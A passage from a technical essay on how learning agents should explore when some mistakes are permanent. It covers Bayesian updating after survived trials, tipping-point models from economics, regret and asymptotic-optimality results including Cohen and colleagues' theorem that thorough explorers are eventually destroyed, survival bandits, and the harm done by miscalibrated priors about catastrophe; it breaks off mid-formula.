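| 998 | 1/1,000 | 1/999 |

To bring its estimate of the risk down to one in a thousand, the agent has to survive 998 trials, and under its own prior it has a one in 999 chance of doing so. The uniform prior gives the first trial a 50% risk, but a prior that assigns lower risk leads to a similar tradeoff. Suppose the agent starts with a density proportional to (1 − r)^98, which puts the average risk at 1%. It has to survive 900 trials to bring this down to 0.1%, and it has about a 10% chance of doing so.

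The trade between risk and evidence does not depend on the shape of the prior. If an activity is either perfectly safe or dangerous, surviving a series of trials multiplies the odds of danger by the chance of surviving the whole series if the activity is dangerous. To cut those odds to a hundredth, the agent must go through trials that would kill it 99 times in 100 if the danger is real. The order and spacing of the trials make no difference.

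Suppose the dangerous case carries a 1% risk of death per trial and the agent starts out thinking both cases are equally likely. The agent must survive about 457 trials to lower its probability of the dangerous case to 1%, and it has roughly a 50% chance of dying before then. An agent that wants to know about rare catastrophes needs other evidence, such as near misses, tests on a model or the records of others who failed.

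Whether the first trial is worth making can still depend heavily on what surviving it would imply about later trials. Suppose three agents each give the first trial a 50% chance of being fatal and plan to take the option on every step, with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 for each trial they survive and nothing from a fatal trial onward. The first agent believes the option is either always safe or always fatal, so surviving once would show that it is safe. The plan is worth 5 to this agent, the same as the safe option. The second agent has the uniform prior over r, which makes the plan worth 1.73. The third knows that every trial has an independent 50% chance of being fatal, which makes the plan worth only 0.91.

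The value of information is zero for all three agents, as it was for the single irreversible trial. Surviving never makes the option look worse, so an agent that was right to start should continue.

Survival does change what an agent should do if it was exposed to a risk it did not choose. If an agent with the uniform prior has survived six trials, however it came to face them, it should continue, since the next trial is fatal with probability 1/8 and the plan is now worth slightly more than 5. It should not have volunteered for the six trials, because its chance of surviving them was only one in seven.

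### Thresholds that nobody can see

In many real cases the danger depends on how far the agent goes, and repeating something it has already survived adds no risk. Economists model this with a stock, such as carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, that causes disaster when it passes an unknown threshold. In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) trace the approach to Kemp's 1976 study of how to eat a cake of unknown size.

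An operator must decide how heavy a load a bridge should carry every day. With no load, the operator's future is worth 5, and each tonne adds 0.1. The bridge collapses if the load passes a limit that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100 tonnes, and the operator then earns nothing more. If the bridge has held Q tonnes so far, the next tonne brings it down with probability 1/(100 − Q), and the operator then loses 5 + 0.1Q. The expected loss from adding another tonne reaches the gain of 0.1 at 25 tonnes, so the operator should stop there. Ignoring the time it takes to add the load, this plan is worth 5.625, against 5 for leaving the bridge empty, and has a 25% chance of causing a collapse.

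Survival affects beliefs differently here than in the repeated trials. A bridge that has held 60 tonnes is certain to hold 60 again, but the risk that the next tonne will break it has risen from 1/100 at the start to 1/40. An operator who inherits a bridge with 60 tonnes on it should keep the load at 60. Tsur and Zemel proved a result of this kind in 1994, and Liski and Salanié prove it under weaker assumptions.

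### Catastrophes that may already be under way

The bridge operator learns at once whether each new load is safe. Liski and Salanié object that this is rarely true of the cases economists care about. The Greenland ice sheet may already have passed the temperature at which it will melt, and nobody would know for a long time. They compare this to skating on thin ice. The first crack triggers the catastrophe, but the ice breaks only later, and until then the skater can still turn back towards the shore.

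In this model, passing the threshold triggers a catastrophe after a random delay, and the planner can observe the catastrophe but not the trigger. The *legacy of the past* is the probability that past actions have already triggered a catastrophe, given that it has not yet occurred. Suppose the bridge starts to crack when the load passes its limit, and a cracked bridge falls at a rate of 0.1 per year, or after ten years on average. An operator who quickly puts 40 tonnes on the bridge begins with a legacy of 40%. If the operator adds no more load and the bridge stays up, the legacy falls to about 20% after ten years and 8% after twenty. Two operators with the same load on identical bridges can therefore have good reason to act differently if one added the load more recently.

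Whether a higher legacy should make a planner bolder or more careful depends on two levels of the stock, Q_E and Q_D. Q_E is the level at which the planner would stop experimenting if it knew that it had triggered nothing so far. Q_D is the level it would aim for if it knew that the catastrophe was coming. Let m(Q) be the gain from a small increase in the stock, h(Q) the chance per unit of stock that the increase passes the threshold, and L(Q) the loss if the catastrophe occurs at stock Q. With a catastrophe rate α and a discount rate δ, the two levels satisfy

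m(Q_E) = [α/(α + δ)] × h(Q_E) × L(Q_E)

m(Q_D) = [α/(α + δ)] × L′(Q_D).

The fraction α/(α + δ) discounts the loss for the delay. A planner at Q_E worries about setting off a catastrophe, so the whole loss matters. A planner at Q_D can no longer prevent the catastrophe and so considers only L′, the amount by which a larger stock makes it worse.

At a discount rate of 5% a year, the fraction is 2/3 for the bridge. Q_E is then 40 tonnes, up from 25 when the collapse was immediate, because a later loss is discounted more. Q_D has no upper limit, because an operator who knows that the bridge is cracked will lose everything whatever the load, and might as well earn as much as possible until then.

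Liski and Salanié's first theorem covers this case, in which Q_E is below Q_D. If the stock starts low, the planner never reduces it and stops somewhere between the two levels. The higher the legacy at the moment of stopping, the higher the final stock. An operator whose legacy is 25% at that point stops at about 44 tonnes instead of 40. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism, and it is rational here because holding back would do little to soften a collapse already on its way.

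Now suppose that the collapse also does damage worth 0.5 for every tonne on the bridge. Q_E drops to about 13 tonnes, and an operator who knew that the bridge was cracked would unload it as fast as possible. Q_D is now below Q_E, so the second theorem applies. An operator who has inherited a load of 40 tonnes should leave it there if the legacy is below 25%. If the legacy is higher, the operator should start unloading, wait for the legacy to fall as the bridge stays up, and then bring the load back to 40 tonnes. A higher legacy makes the operator more careful for longer, but the final load is the same.

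Liski and Salanié simulate both cases for an epidemic that might overwhelm the health system. When the planner puts most weight on the economy, Q_E is 50 infected people and Q_D is 110, and infections rise from 32 to a level that increases with the initial legacy. When the planner puts most weight on lives, it begins with a complete lockdown, and infections fall from 230 before gradually returning to that level. The link between the *initial* legacy and total experimentation in the first case rests partly on these simulations, because Liski and Salanié prove it only for a simple carbon-budget model, in which a high enough legacy even makes it optimal to emit without limit.

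They also suggest that the model may explain why Sweden had lighter Covid-19 restrictions than Finland and Norway, yet ended up with similar exposure to the virus and similar excess deaths. On this reading, the Swedish authorities believed that the catastrophe was already on its way. The theorems do not fit this explanation well. A high legacy makes the planner bolder only in the first case, where it also changes the final level of infections. In the second case, the paths end at the same level, but the planner with the higher legacy imposes a stricter lockdown.

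### Why survival can make an agent more careful

*Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) studies a similar problem in which the agent can neither reduce the stock nor soften the catastrophe. Each action brings an immediate payoff and adds to the stock. Once the stock passes an unknown tipping point, a catastrophe that would end all payoffs arrives at a constant rate. The agent does not see when the stock passes that point. If its actions did not affect the risk, the agent would choose the one with the highest immediate payoff, which the paper calls the myopic action.

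Three effects move the agent away from that action or back towards it. The *irreversibility effect* makes it act less while the tipping point may still be ahead, because its additions to the stock are permanent and bring that point closer. This effect would exist even if the agent knew exactly where the tipping point was.

The *pseudo-learning effect* comes from survival. The longer the agent goes without a catastrophe, the more likely the tipping point still lies ahead. This good news makes the agent more cautious, because an agent that has probably not passed the tipping point can still keep the risk at zero for a while by acting less, whereas one that has probably passed it has little left to protect.

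Guillouet and Martimort give an example with two possible tipping points. There is a 90% chance that the agent passed the tipping point at the start, and a 10% chance that the tipping point is at a stock of 10. The myopic action is 2, the discount rate is 0.01, and the catastrophe rate is 1 once the agent is past the tipping point. The agent starts with an action of 1.85, close to the myopic one, because it is probably too late for caution to help. An agent that knew the tipping point was at 10 would start at 0.59.

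After five units of time without a catastrophe, the probability that the agent passed the tipping point at the start has dropped from 90% to about 6%. By then the agent is acting more cautiously than one that knew the truth from the start, partly because it acted more boldly early on and is now closer to 10. It reaches 10 after 18.3 units of time, compared with 24.7 for the informed agent. Each switches permanently to the myopic action when it reaches 10.

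The *end-of-support effect* appears as the stock nears the highest level at which the tipping point could lie. By then the agent is almost sure that it has passed the tipping point, so it has less and less reason to hold back. In the two-point example, this changes the last action before 10 by only about a millionth. But if the tipping point can lie anywhere in a continuous range, the action rises back to the myopic level as the stock approaches the top of the range.

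That last rise occurs only because the agent cannot tell when it has passed the tipping point. If it could tell immediately, reaching the top of the range without noticing anything would mean that the tipping point was just ahead. With the same discount and catastrophe rates, the agent would slow to an action of about 0.2 there, a tenth of the myopic level.

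## What can be guaranteed where some mistakes are permanent

A Bayes-optimal policy may do badly in the agent's actual environment, so theorists have looked for stronger guarantees that hold in every environment of some class. Such guarantees exist when every mistake is recoverable, but most of these guarantees are impossible when some mistakes are permanent, and a weaker one that remains possible is dangerous.

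### Heaven and hell

In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* and again in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, gave a simple case in which no agent can be guaranteed to do well. The agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and faces one of two environments. In the first environment, an agent that starts with action 1 gets a reward of 1 on every step ("heaven"), and one that starts with action 0 gets 0 on every step ("hell"). In the second environment, the two actions are swapped. Actions after the first step make no difference.

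*Regret* is the reward an agent loses compared with a reference policy, here the optimal policy for the true environment. After m steps, an agent that started with action 1 has a regret of 0 in one environment and m in the other. An agent that chooses its first action by tossing a fair coin has an expected regret of m/2 in both, and no policy has a lower worst-case expected regret.

A Bayesian agent takes action 1 if it gives the first environment a probability above 1/2, so its choice rests entirely on its prior.

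Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, calls a class of environments learnable if some algorithm has sublinear regret in every environment in the class, meaning that its regret per step approaches zero. The heaven-and-hell pair is not learnable, and neither is the running example when failure is permanent. The table gives the undiscounted regret of three policies after m steps.

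| Policy | Option good | Option bad, failure recoverable | Option bad, failure permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try at once | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5m |
| Try after t safe steps | 0.5t | 0.5 | 0.5(m − t) |
| Never try | 0.5m | 0 | 0 |

An agent that tries the option at once never loses more than half a unit if failure is recoverable. When failure is permanent, an agent's regrets in the good and bad cases always add up to 0.5m, so reducing one increases the other.

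### Recoverable environments and a growing horizon

Leike's own recoverability condition compares two agents. One follows the worst possible policy for a while and then switches to the best one, and the other follows the best policy from the start. An environment meets the condition if the difference between their expected future values shrinks to zero, however long the first agent followed the worst policy. A Thompson sampling agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Leike shows that Thompson sampling has sublinear regret in environments that meet the condition.

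The exact Bayesian agent needs a further condition. Hutter proved that in recoverable MDPs with finitely many states, the value of the Bayes-optimal policy approaches the best attainable value if the agent's *effective horizon* keeps growing. This is the number of future steps that carry nearly all the weight in the agent's total reward. With a constant discount factor of 0.9, the next 44 steps always carry 99% of the weight. If the reward at step t instead has weight 1/t², an agent at step t must look about 99t steps ahead to cover the same share.

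The proof relies on the fact that an agent can explore a finite recoverable environment to any given level of confidence in a fixed number of steps. An agent with a growing horizon could forget everything it knew, explore again from scratch, and still use only a vanishing share of its horizon. So there is always a policy that is nearly optimal in every environment of the class. The Bayesian agent does at least as well as this policy on average over its posterior, and the posterior probability of the true environment does not vanish, so the agent cannot keep doing much worse than the policy in the true environment.

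The running example shows why the horizon matters. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that gives the untested option a 5% chance of being good never tries it, even if failure is recoverable. If the option is in fact good, the agent misses half the available reward forever. With weights of 1/t², a single bad step eventually becomes negligible compared with the future, and the same agent tries the option after about forty steps. If failure is permanent, the probability threshold for trying the option stays at 0.5 even with a growing horizon.

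Leike adds that a Bayesian agent whose horizon stays bounded can fail even in finite recoverable environments, because a dogmatic prior can keep it from ever testing its beliefs.

Other results extend the positive case beyond finite MDPs. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* proves that if some policy reaches the best long-run average reward in every environment of a class, the Bayes-optimal policy does too. No policy does this in the heaven-and-hell pair, so the failure there is not specific to Bayesian agents. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) constructs a policy for any countable class of recoverable environments. The policy repeatedly assumes it is in each environment of the class and tries to get close to the highest average reward that environment would allow. It gives up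 on an attempt when the evidence against the environment becomes strong enough. This approach is reasonable only if the agent can still try again after a failed attempt.

### Optimal from where the agent stands

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter suggests counting the wrong first action as a single error instead of m lost rewards, because he thinks it unfair to blame an agent heavily for one decision it had too little information to get right. *Asymptotic optimality* similarly compares the value of the agent's policy with the best value still attainable from the agent's current position, so it ignores anything the agent has already lost.

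Call the difference between these two values the gap. Lattimore and Hutter defined two versions of the property, both of which must hold in every *computable* environment, meaning one whose probabilities a computer program could calculate to any desired accuracy:

- *Strong asymptotic optimality* means that the gap goes to zero with probability 1.
- *Weak asymptotic optimality* means that the average of the gap over all steps so far goes to zero with probability 1.

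Suppose one arm of a bandit gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3. An agent that learns which arm is better but still pulls the worse one at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on can satisfy the weak version, because these pulls become rare, but not the strong version, because the gap returns to the same size at each of them.

An agent that is already in a trap counts as optimal because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, the best policy would do just as badly from there. In the heaven-and-hell pair, every agent is optimal from the second step on, including one that is in hell.

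Despite this leniency, the exact Bayesian agent is not asymptotically optimal in general. Orseau proved that for any prior over the computable environments, there is an environment in which, from some point on, the agent falls short of the best attainable value by half the maximum. He called this the "good enough effect" because the agent eventually judges its current strategy good enough and expects to lose more reward by exploring further than it would gain. If the environment later changes in a way that only exploration could reveal, the agent does not detect the change.

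Agents that achieve asymptotic optimality have to keep exploring. Cohen and colleagues discuss three: Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal under ordinary discounting, and BayesExp is weakly so. Both explore when they expect to gain enough information. Cohen and colleagues also call Thompson sampling weakly asymptotically optimal, but Leike proved a slightly different property, that the *expected* gap goes to zero, and left open whether the weak version holds.

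This exploration can lose a lot of reward even where there is no danger. In an example adapted from Leike, a familiar arm gives a reward of 0.99. One of a hundred other arms gives 1, and the rest give 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Bayes-optimal policy is to pull the familiar arm forever, which loses 0.01 per step compared with the best arm. Thompson sampling tries about fifty of the other arms before it finds the best one. Over the first hundred steps, the Bayesian agent loses 1 unit of reward and the Thompson sampler loses about 50. The Bayesian agent would take about 5,000 steps to lose as much.

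### Why exploring enough leads to destruction

Cohen and colleagues prove that asymptotic optimality can be fatal to an agent as well as reduce its reward. They consider agents that must learn in any computable environment, without resets, and that receive rewards between 0 and 1. They scale values to the same range, so a value of 1 means maximal reward forever.

The theorem requires one assumption about the true environment, called *No Heaven*, which is that the agent's value never gets arbitrarily close to 1. The agent may still receive the maximal reward infinitely often, as long as it does not receive nearly maximal rewards throughout its effective horizon. Without this assumption, an agent that had found a lasting source of nearly maximal rewards could safely stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that their results apply to all existing asymptotically optimal agents even if the assumption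 fails.

The main step is a lemma called "Try Everything". If a situation recurs forever and a strongly asymptotically optimal agent can recognize it, then with probability 1 the agent infinitely often starts from that situation and follows any given plan that a program could carry out, for any given number of steps.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the plan is to jump off a roof, and the agent jumps five times and then never again, although it keeps returning to the roof. A second environment behaves exactly like the true one until the sixth jump, then gives the maximal reward forever. The agent has the same experiences in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both. Because the second environment is computable, an asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in it too. But on each visit to the roof in that environment, the agent could get a value of 1 by jumping, while its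 actual value stays below 1 by the No Heaven assumption. This gap keeps recurring, so the agent cannot be asymptotically optimal.

A plan with several steps needs one more argument. If the agent completes all but the last step infinitely often, it is infinitely often one step away from the imagined heaven. By the same reasoning, it must also take the last step infinitely often.

The theorem follows quickly. Suppose that in some recurring situation, a certain plan would destroy the agent with a probability of at least ε. The agent carries out this plan infinitely often, and its chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most

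(1 − ε)^n,

which goes to zero. With ε = 1%, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent is either "destroyed" or "incapacitated" with probability 1. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, they prove the same for dangers that the agent meets at a positive long-run frequency. Such an agent might escape a danger that it meets only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on.

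The proof works for every event, so a user of the theorem can define destruction as anything, such as a reward of 0 forever. An agent is incapacitated when destruction has become inaccessible to it, meaning that after some time, no recognizable recurring opportunity carries even a small fixed chance of destruction. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent in the real world could reach this state only by losing much of its ordinary capacity, since even a pen gives a person the capacity for self-destruction.

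"Incapacitated" also covers milder cases. A robot counts as incapacitated if engineers repair the only dangerous staircase in its world. So does an agent whose danger fades quickly enough. For example, if the first attempt is fatal with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/9, the third with probability 1/16 and so on, the agent has a 50% chance of surviving infinitely many attempts. The theorem therefore shows that a thorough explorer cannot survive a danger that stays both recognizable and available, not that every thorough explorer comes to harm.

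The theorem also does not specify when the destruction happens. In a finite-time experiment, Cohen and colleagues tested Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling on a simulated grid in which about a fifth of the squares were permanent traps. All three explored until they fell into a trap.

The theorem's reach depends mostly on requiring the agent to do well in *every* computable environment, including one that rewards the sixth jump with paradise. An agent that could rule out such environments in advance would not have to jump. One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful.

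### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

The exact Bayesian agent does not have to try everything, and Cohen and colleagues give an example in which it stops exploring. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives 0 before some unknown step i, and 1 from step i on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 always giving 0, and probability 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each i = 0, 1, 2, and so on. The discount factor is 0.9.

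At step 0, action 1 is already good with probability 1/4. If the agent tests it once and then uses whichever action is better, its scaled value is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875.

Never testing has a value of 0.5, so the agent should explore. This is the recoverable running example with p = 0.25 and its values divided by ten.

Now suppose the agent tests action 1 at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out every i up to 100. The remaining values of i had a total prior probability of 1/204, compared with 1/2 for "never". After the update, the agent gives "never" a probability of 102/103 and all later values of i together a probability of 1/103. Even if the next test were certain to succeed whenever i is finite, it would be worth at most

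(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455.

This is less than 0.5, so the agent never tests action 1 again. If action 1 becomes good at step 1,000, the agent will from then on earn half of what it could.

Step 100 is a cautious choice, because a failure at step 9 already ends exploration permanently. After a failed test at step t, the agent assigns probability 1/(t + 3) to action 1 becoming good later. At step 9 this probability is 1/12, which is below the trial threshold of 1/11 in the recoverable example.

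In Cohen and colleagues' example, a failed test loses only one step's reward, and the agent stops testing when the expected gain no longer justifies that loss. The example therefore doesn't support their remark that AIXI may stop exploring because of the risk. If a failed test were fatal, the agent would never start testing, because the probability that action 1 has already become good rises over time towards 1/2, the threshold for an irreversible trial, but never reaches it.

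### Is Bayes-optimality the better standard?

Cohen has argued that little can be said in general about how much a Bayesian agent will explore or learn, because that depends on its prior, and almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior. He was replying to a reader of his forum post about the paper *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, who suggested that it seemed natural to aim for Bayes-optimality if asymptotic optimality leads to destruction and Bayes-optimality does not. Cohen agreed that a Bayes-optimal agent balances learning and staying safe better than an asymptotically optimal one, but he did not think this meant it would strike the right balance.

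Leike proves that for any computable policy, including one that does nothing, some prior makes the policy as close to Bayes-optimal as one likes. Ordinary disagreements between priors can matter just as much. In the irreversible example, an agent with p = 0.4 never tries the option, while an agent with p = 0.6 tries it at once and accepts what it estimates is a 40% chance of permanent failure. Both policies are Bayes-optimal, regardless of which agent's estimate is closer to the truth. Cohen prefers to have a person or some other trusted agent do the exploring, as in the paper's Mentee agent, which learns from a mentor.

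Another reader objected that people already know the laws of physics will not change tomorrow, so they do not need the exhaustive exploration that the theorem assumes. Cohen answered that people are only fairly sure of this. He argued that more realistic kinds of uncertainty leave the same choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

*Musings on Exploration* argues more forcefully for the Bayesian standard, on the grounds that endless exploration guarantees catastrophe wherever there are irreversible traps. Its examples of actions nobody should take just to see what happens include launching a nuclear arsenal and overwriting one's own source code with random bits. On this view, an agent should explore only for the expected gain, as the exact Bayesian agent does. The essay also suggests that most real traps leave clues elsewhere. For example, small nuclear tests show what a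 large exchange would do.

A commenter on the essay replied that such clues are sometimes missing, and that what counts as a trap depends on how one describes the uncertainty. Suppose action A leads to heaven with probability 70% and to hell otherwise, while action B leads to each with probability 50%. If this is a single environment with random outcomes, A is optimal and an agent that takes it has no regret, even if it ends up in hell. If hidden facts settle the outcomes in advance, the same situation is a mixture of several environments. Assuming the two outcomes are independent, an agent that knew these facts would reach heaven 85% of the time. Compared with that agent, every policy has positive regret on average, including taking A.

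The Bayesian agent's choice is the same under both descriptions, because it depends only on the average over environments. The commenter concluded that designers can't realistically build an agent that will almost certainly cope with every trap, but can aim for one that is optimal given their own beliefs. That is a good reason not to measure success by regret against an all-knowing policy. It does not answer Cohen's worry, because a designer's beliefs can be wrong in ways that only a dangerous trial would reveal.

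### When accumulated losses end the game

In the examples so far, a single act causes the permanent failure. Often the failure builds up from losses that the agent could survive one at a time. A doctor may have to stop a clinical trial when too many patients have done badly, and an investor has to stop when the money runs out. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) studies a bandit that can fail in this way. The agent starts with a budget B and at each step chooses one of K arms, which pays a random reward between −1 and 1 that is added to the budget. Play ends when the budget reaches zero or after T steps.

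In an ordinary bandit without ruin, good algorithms have regret that grows only with the logarithm of T. Riou and colleagues prove that no policy can achieve sublinear regret in the survival bandit. For every policy, there is some set of arms on which a different policy earns more by an amount proportional to T. For example, if the agent has a budget of 1, and one arm always gives 1 while the other always gives −1, a wrong first pull ruins the agent, as in heaven and hell. With a budget of 2, the agent could survive one wrong pull and switch to the good arm.

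Since no policy is best for all arms, Riou and colleagues look for one that is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well for all arms and better for some. They start with the probability of ruin. Suppose each pull of an arm wins 1 with probability a, loses 1 with probability b, and otherwise pays 0. If a is greater than b, an agent that pulls only this arm is eventually ruined with probability

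(b/a)^B.

If a is not greater than b, ruin is certain in the long run.

An agent that does not know the arms' reward distributions can divide its budget among the arms and stop pulling each one once its share is gone. Ruin then requires every arm to lose its whole share, so the probability of ruin is the product of each arm's probability of losing its share. Riou and colleagues show that the order in which the agent pulls the arms does not affect this probability. They also show that any policy with a lower probability of ruin for some reward distributions has a higher probability for others.

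Their main experiment has three arms and a budget of 9. The first arm wins with probability 0.5 and loses with probability 0.4. The second wins with probability 0.1 and loses with probability 0.05, and the third loses more often than it wins. With a share of 3 for each arm, the probability of ruin is

(0.4/0.5)^3 × (0.05/0.1)^3 × 1 = 0.064.

An agent that knew the arms' reward distributions could do much better. If it pulled only the second arm, its probability of ruin would be 0.5^9, or about 0.2%. But the second arm earns only 0.05 per pull on average, compared with 0.1 for the first. The agent would therefore build up its budget with the second arm before switching to the first.

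Budget-splitting keeps ruin rare but can leave the agent with a mediocre arm permanently, because it may abandon the best arm after a few early losses. Riou and colleagues fix this by letting the agent start exploring again, with larger shares, whenever its budget passes a new milestone. If the agent knows T and spaces the milestones accordingly, the policy is Pareto-optimal for total reward. Riou and colleagues prove this for rewards of −1, 0 and 1, and conjecture that it also holds for all rewards between −1 and 1.

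In 200 simulated runs of up to 20,000 steps, this policy was ruined 4.5% of the time, compared with 10% for UCB, a standard algorithm that favours rarely tried arms, and 30% for Thompson sampling. The difference between 4.5% and the theoretical 6.4% could easily be due to chance, but Thompson sampling was clearly worse.

Pareto-optimality is a weak guarantee. Both first actions in the heaven-and-hell pair are Pareto-optimal, and Leike proves that every policy is Pareto-optimal in the class of all computable environments. The formula for ruin is more useful in practice, because a designer can use it to calculate how much a larger budget reduces the probability of ruin. Doubling the budget in the experiment from 9 to 18 would square that probability, reducing it from 6.4% to about 0.4%.

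In *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods*, Veroutis and Godin (2024) propose an agent that maximizes its expected final budget minus a penalty λ times the probability of ruin. It estimates both quantities by resampling the rewards it has already seen. In 1,000 simulated runs with eight arms, UCB survived all 500 steps in 19.5% of runs and ended with an average budget of 0.81. With λ = 0, the new agent survived in 34.6% of runs and averaged 1.49. With λ = 100, it survived in 73.6% and averaged 1.84.

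Veroutis and Godin explain that prudence can raise rewards because ruin prevents the agent from earning anything later. But an exact calculation with λ = 0 would already include that loss, so no penalty could raise the average final budget. The improvement at λ = 100 suggests that the agent's estimates, based on a few past rewards, lead it to take too much risk, and that the penalty partly corrects this. At λ = 1,000, survival rose only to 74.6% and the average budget fell to 1.74.

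## How a wrong prior about catastrophe does harm

When some mistakes are permanent, no policy does well in every environment, so an agent's performance depends heavily on its prior. Suppose a lottery picks the environment, and the prior matches the lottery's probabilities. Then the expected reward the agent calculates for a policy is also the average reward that policy would earn over many draws. The agent follows the policy with the highest expected reward, so no other policy, however cautious, can do better on average. If another policy does do better on average, the prior must differ from the lottery's probabilities.

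This *calibration argument* is about excess harm. An agent that correctly gives an irreversible trial a 60% chance of success will make the trial, and four in ten such agents will fail permanently. Agents that make the trial still have an average payoff of 6, compared with 5 for agents that stay with the safe option.

Suppose the agent believes that the untested option is good with probability 0.6, but only one in ten options of this kind is good. If failure is permanent, the agent expects 6 from the trial, so it makes the trial and averages 1, when it could have had 5 by declining the trial. If failure is recoverable, it expects 7.8 and averages 5.05. Its mistake loses it nothing in this case, because an agent with the correct belief of 0.1 would have made the trial too. If no option of this kind were ever good, false confidence would lose the agent 5 when failure is permanent but only 0.5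 when it is recoverable.

The same reasoning gives a general limit on the damage. Write w(ν) for the prior probability of an environment ν and c(ν) for its chance in the lottery. Let B(ν) be the value in ν of the policy that is Bayes-optimal under w, and A(ν) the value of the policy that is best for the lottery. The wrong prior loses the agent Σ c(ν)[A(ν) − B(ν)] on average. The sum Σ w(ν)[A(ν) − B(ν)] cannot be above zero, since no policy beats the agent's own under w. Subtracting it gives

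loss ≤ Σ [c(ν) − w(ν)] × [A(ν) − B(ν)].

Each term multiplies an error in the prior by the difference the choice of policy makes in that environment. In the irreversible example, the limit on the loss is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 5, and the actual loss is 4. If failure brings −10 per step forever, a good trial is worth 110 more than a bad one, so each percentage point of overconfidence adds 1.1 to the trial's estimated value.

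The loss can be almost total. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct a lottery in which the first action AIXI takes nearly always leads to hell and any other first action to heaven. AIXI's average reward there is almost zero, while agents that start with a different action get nearly the maximum.

If a world occurs only once, the agent's prior can't be compared with how often such worlds occur. Calibration can then only mean that about one in ten of the things to which the agent gives a 10% probability turn out to be true. An agent can be well calibrated in this sense on everyday matters and still be badly wrong about catastrophes, which make up very few of the cases.

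### Four kinds of error

A prior can be wrong about catastrophe in at least four ways. The table gives an example of each, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a safe option worth 5.

| Error | What the agent believes | What is true | Trial's expected value | Trial's actual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe left out | p = 0.2, and a bad trial costs one step | p = 0.2, and failure is permanent | 5.6 | 2 |
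| Probability too small | p = 0.6 | p = 0.1 | 6 | 1 |
| Loss too small | p = 0.6, and failure pays 0 per step | p = 0.6, and failure pays −10 per step | 6 | −34 |
| Wrong generalisation | p = 0.95, because 18 other options were good | p = 0.1, because this option is of another kind | 9.5 | 1 |

If a prior leaves out a catastrophe, no evidence can raise its probability above zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior and zero times anything is zero. A small prior probability can still rise. Suppose a robot gives a staircase a 20% chance of holding and gives a 1% chance that a fall would be permanent. Trying the stairs is worth 5.56. The robot then sees a deep shaft under the stairs, which is thirty times as likely if a fall would be permanent as if it would not. The 1% rises to 23% and the value of trying falls to 4.76, too little to justify climbing, so the robot stays where it is. A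 robot that started at 0% would still climb after seeing the shaft, because its probability of a permanent fall would remain 0%.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that, outside toy problems, no set of hypotheses an agent could compute with will include an exact description of the world, because the world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex. Bayes' rule still gives the agent a posterior, but that posterior may not settle on anything useful for making decisions. A designer therefore cannot assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment, though what they leave out need not be a catastrophe.

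If an agent considers a catastrophe possible but gives it too little weight, evidence could in principle correct the error, but when failure is permanent the evidence tends to arrive too late. The earlier example offered a choice between a safe reward of 0.5 and a reward of 0.6 with a 2% risk of permanent failure per pull, at a discount factor of 0.99. An agent that puts the risk at 0.1% expects 54.6 from pulling on every step. It gets about 20 on average, when the safe option would have given it 50. If the agent also gives some probability to the true figure of 2%, each pull it survives makes it more confident in the wrong figure, and after 50 pulls the odds on the true one have fallen to 38% of what they were.

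An agent can assign accurate probabilities and still be wrong about the size of the loss. In the table, the agent that expects failure to yield 0 is right about how often the trial fails, so a record of its forecasts would look excellent and would not reveal the error.

Wrong generalisation is a mistake about how much the results of one action reveal about another. Suppose a robot has watched 18 wooden staircases hold and now meets its first iron one. If it assumes that all staircases share one unknown proportion of sound ones, and started with every proportion equally likely, it gives the iron staircase a 19/20 probability of holding. If it assumes that iron staircases have a separate, unrelated proportion, again with every value equally likely, the probability is 1/2. The robot can't tell from its observations which assumption is right. Leike and Hutter cite a theorem of Hutter's that AIXI's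 estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value as it follows that policy, but there is no such result for actions it does not take. An agent may therefore predict everything that happens to it correctly and still be wrong about an action it has never tried.

### Losses too rare to learn from

Economists have argued about whether data can ever correct beliefs about the worst losses. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proved his *dismal theorem*, that no finite amount of data can correct these beliefs if the possible losses have no limit.

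Let C be society's future consumption after any climate damage, with present consumption set at 1. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to a poorer society, and Weitzman sets its value at C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable. The average of C^(−η) over all possible futures, apart from a factor for impatience, is how much present consumption society should give up for one extra guaranteed unit in the future. Weitzman uses this average to gauge how much disasters should influence present decisions.

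If the logarithm of C has a normal distribution with mean μ and a known spread s, the average is

exp(−ημ + η²s²/2),

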